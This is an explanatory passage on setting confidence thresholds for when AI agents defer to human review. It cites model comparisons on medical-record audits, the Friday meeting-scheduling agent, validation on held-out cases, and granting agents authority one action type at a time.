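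Two models can need different thresholds even when their overall accuracy is similar. In a test on 750 medical-record audits, *READY or Not* found that GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The amount of review depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which can change with each new version.

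Like Derner's robot system, Shaikh's design keeps probabilities and costs separate, so the team needs only to recalculate the thresholds when prices change or a better model becomes available to take over. If the model doing the original work changes, the team also needs new examples of its successes and failures.

Some new thresholds will change few decisions. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalties for postponing meetings and keeping people waiting, Friday's behaviour barely changed near the values they were using, though it changed sharply elsewhere. Friday asked its user most often when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate, because it could safely decide alone when the penalty was low and safely decide not to postpone when it was very high.

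If a team uses 149 audits to choose a new threshold, it also can't use them to show that the threshold works, because the threshold may fit chance features of that sample. *READY or Not* therefore requires a new test on unused cases after any such change. If the results justify giving an agent more authority, Jarmak recommends extending it to one kind of action at a time. For example, a good record of restarting servers is not evidence that an agent can safely delete data.
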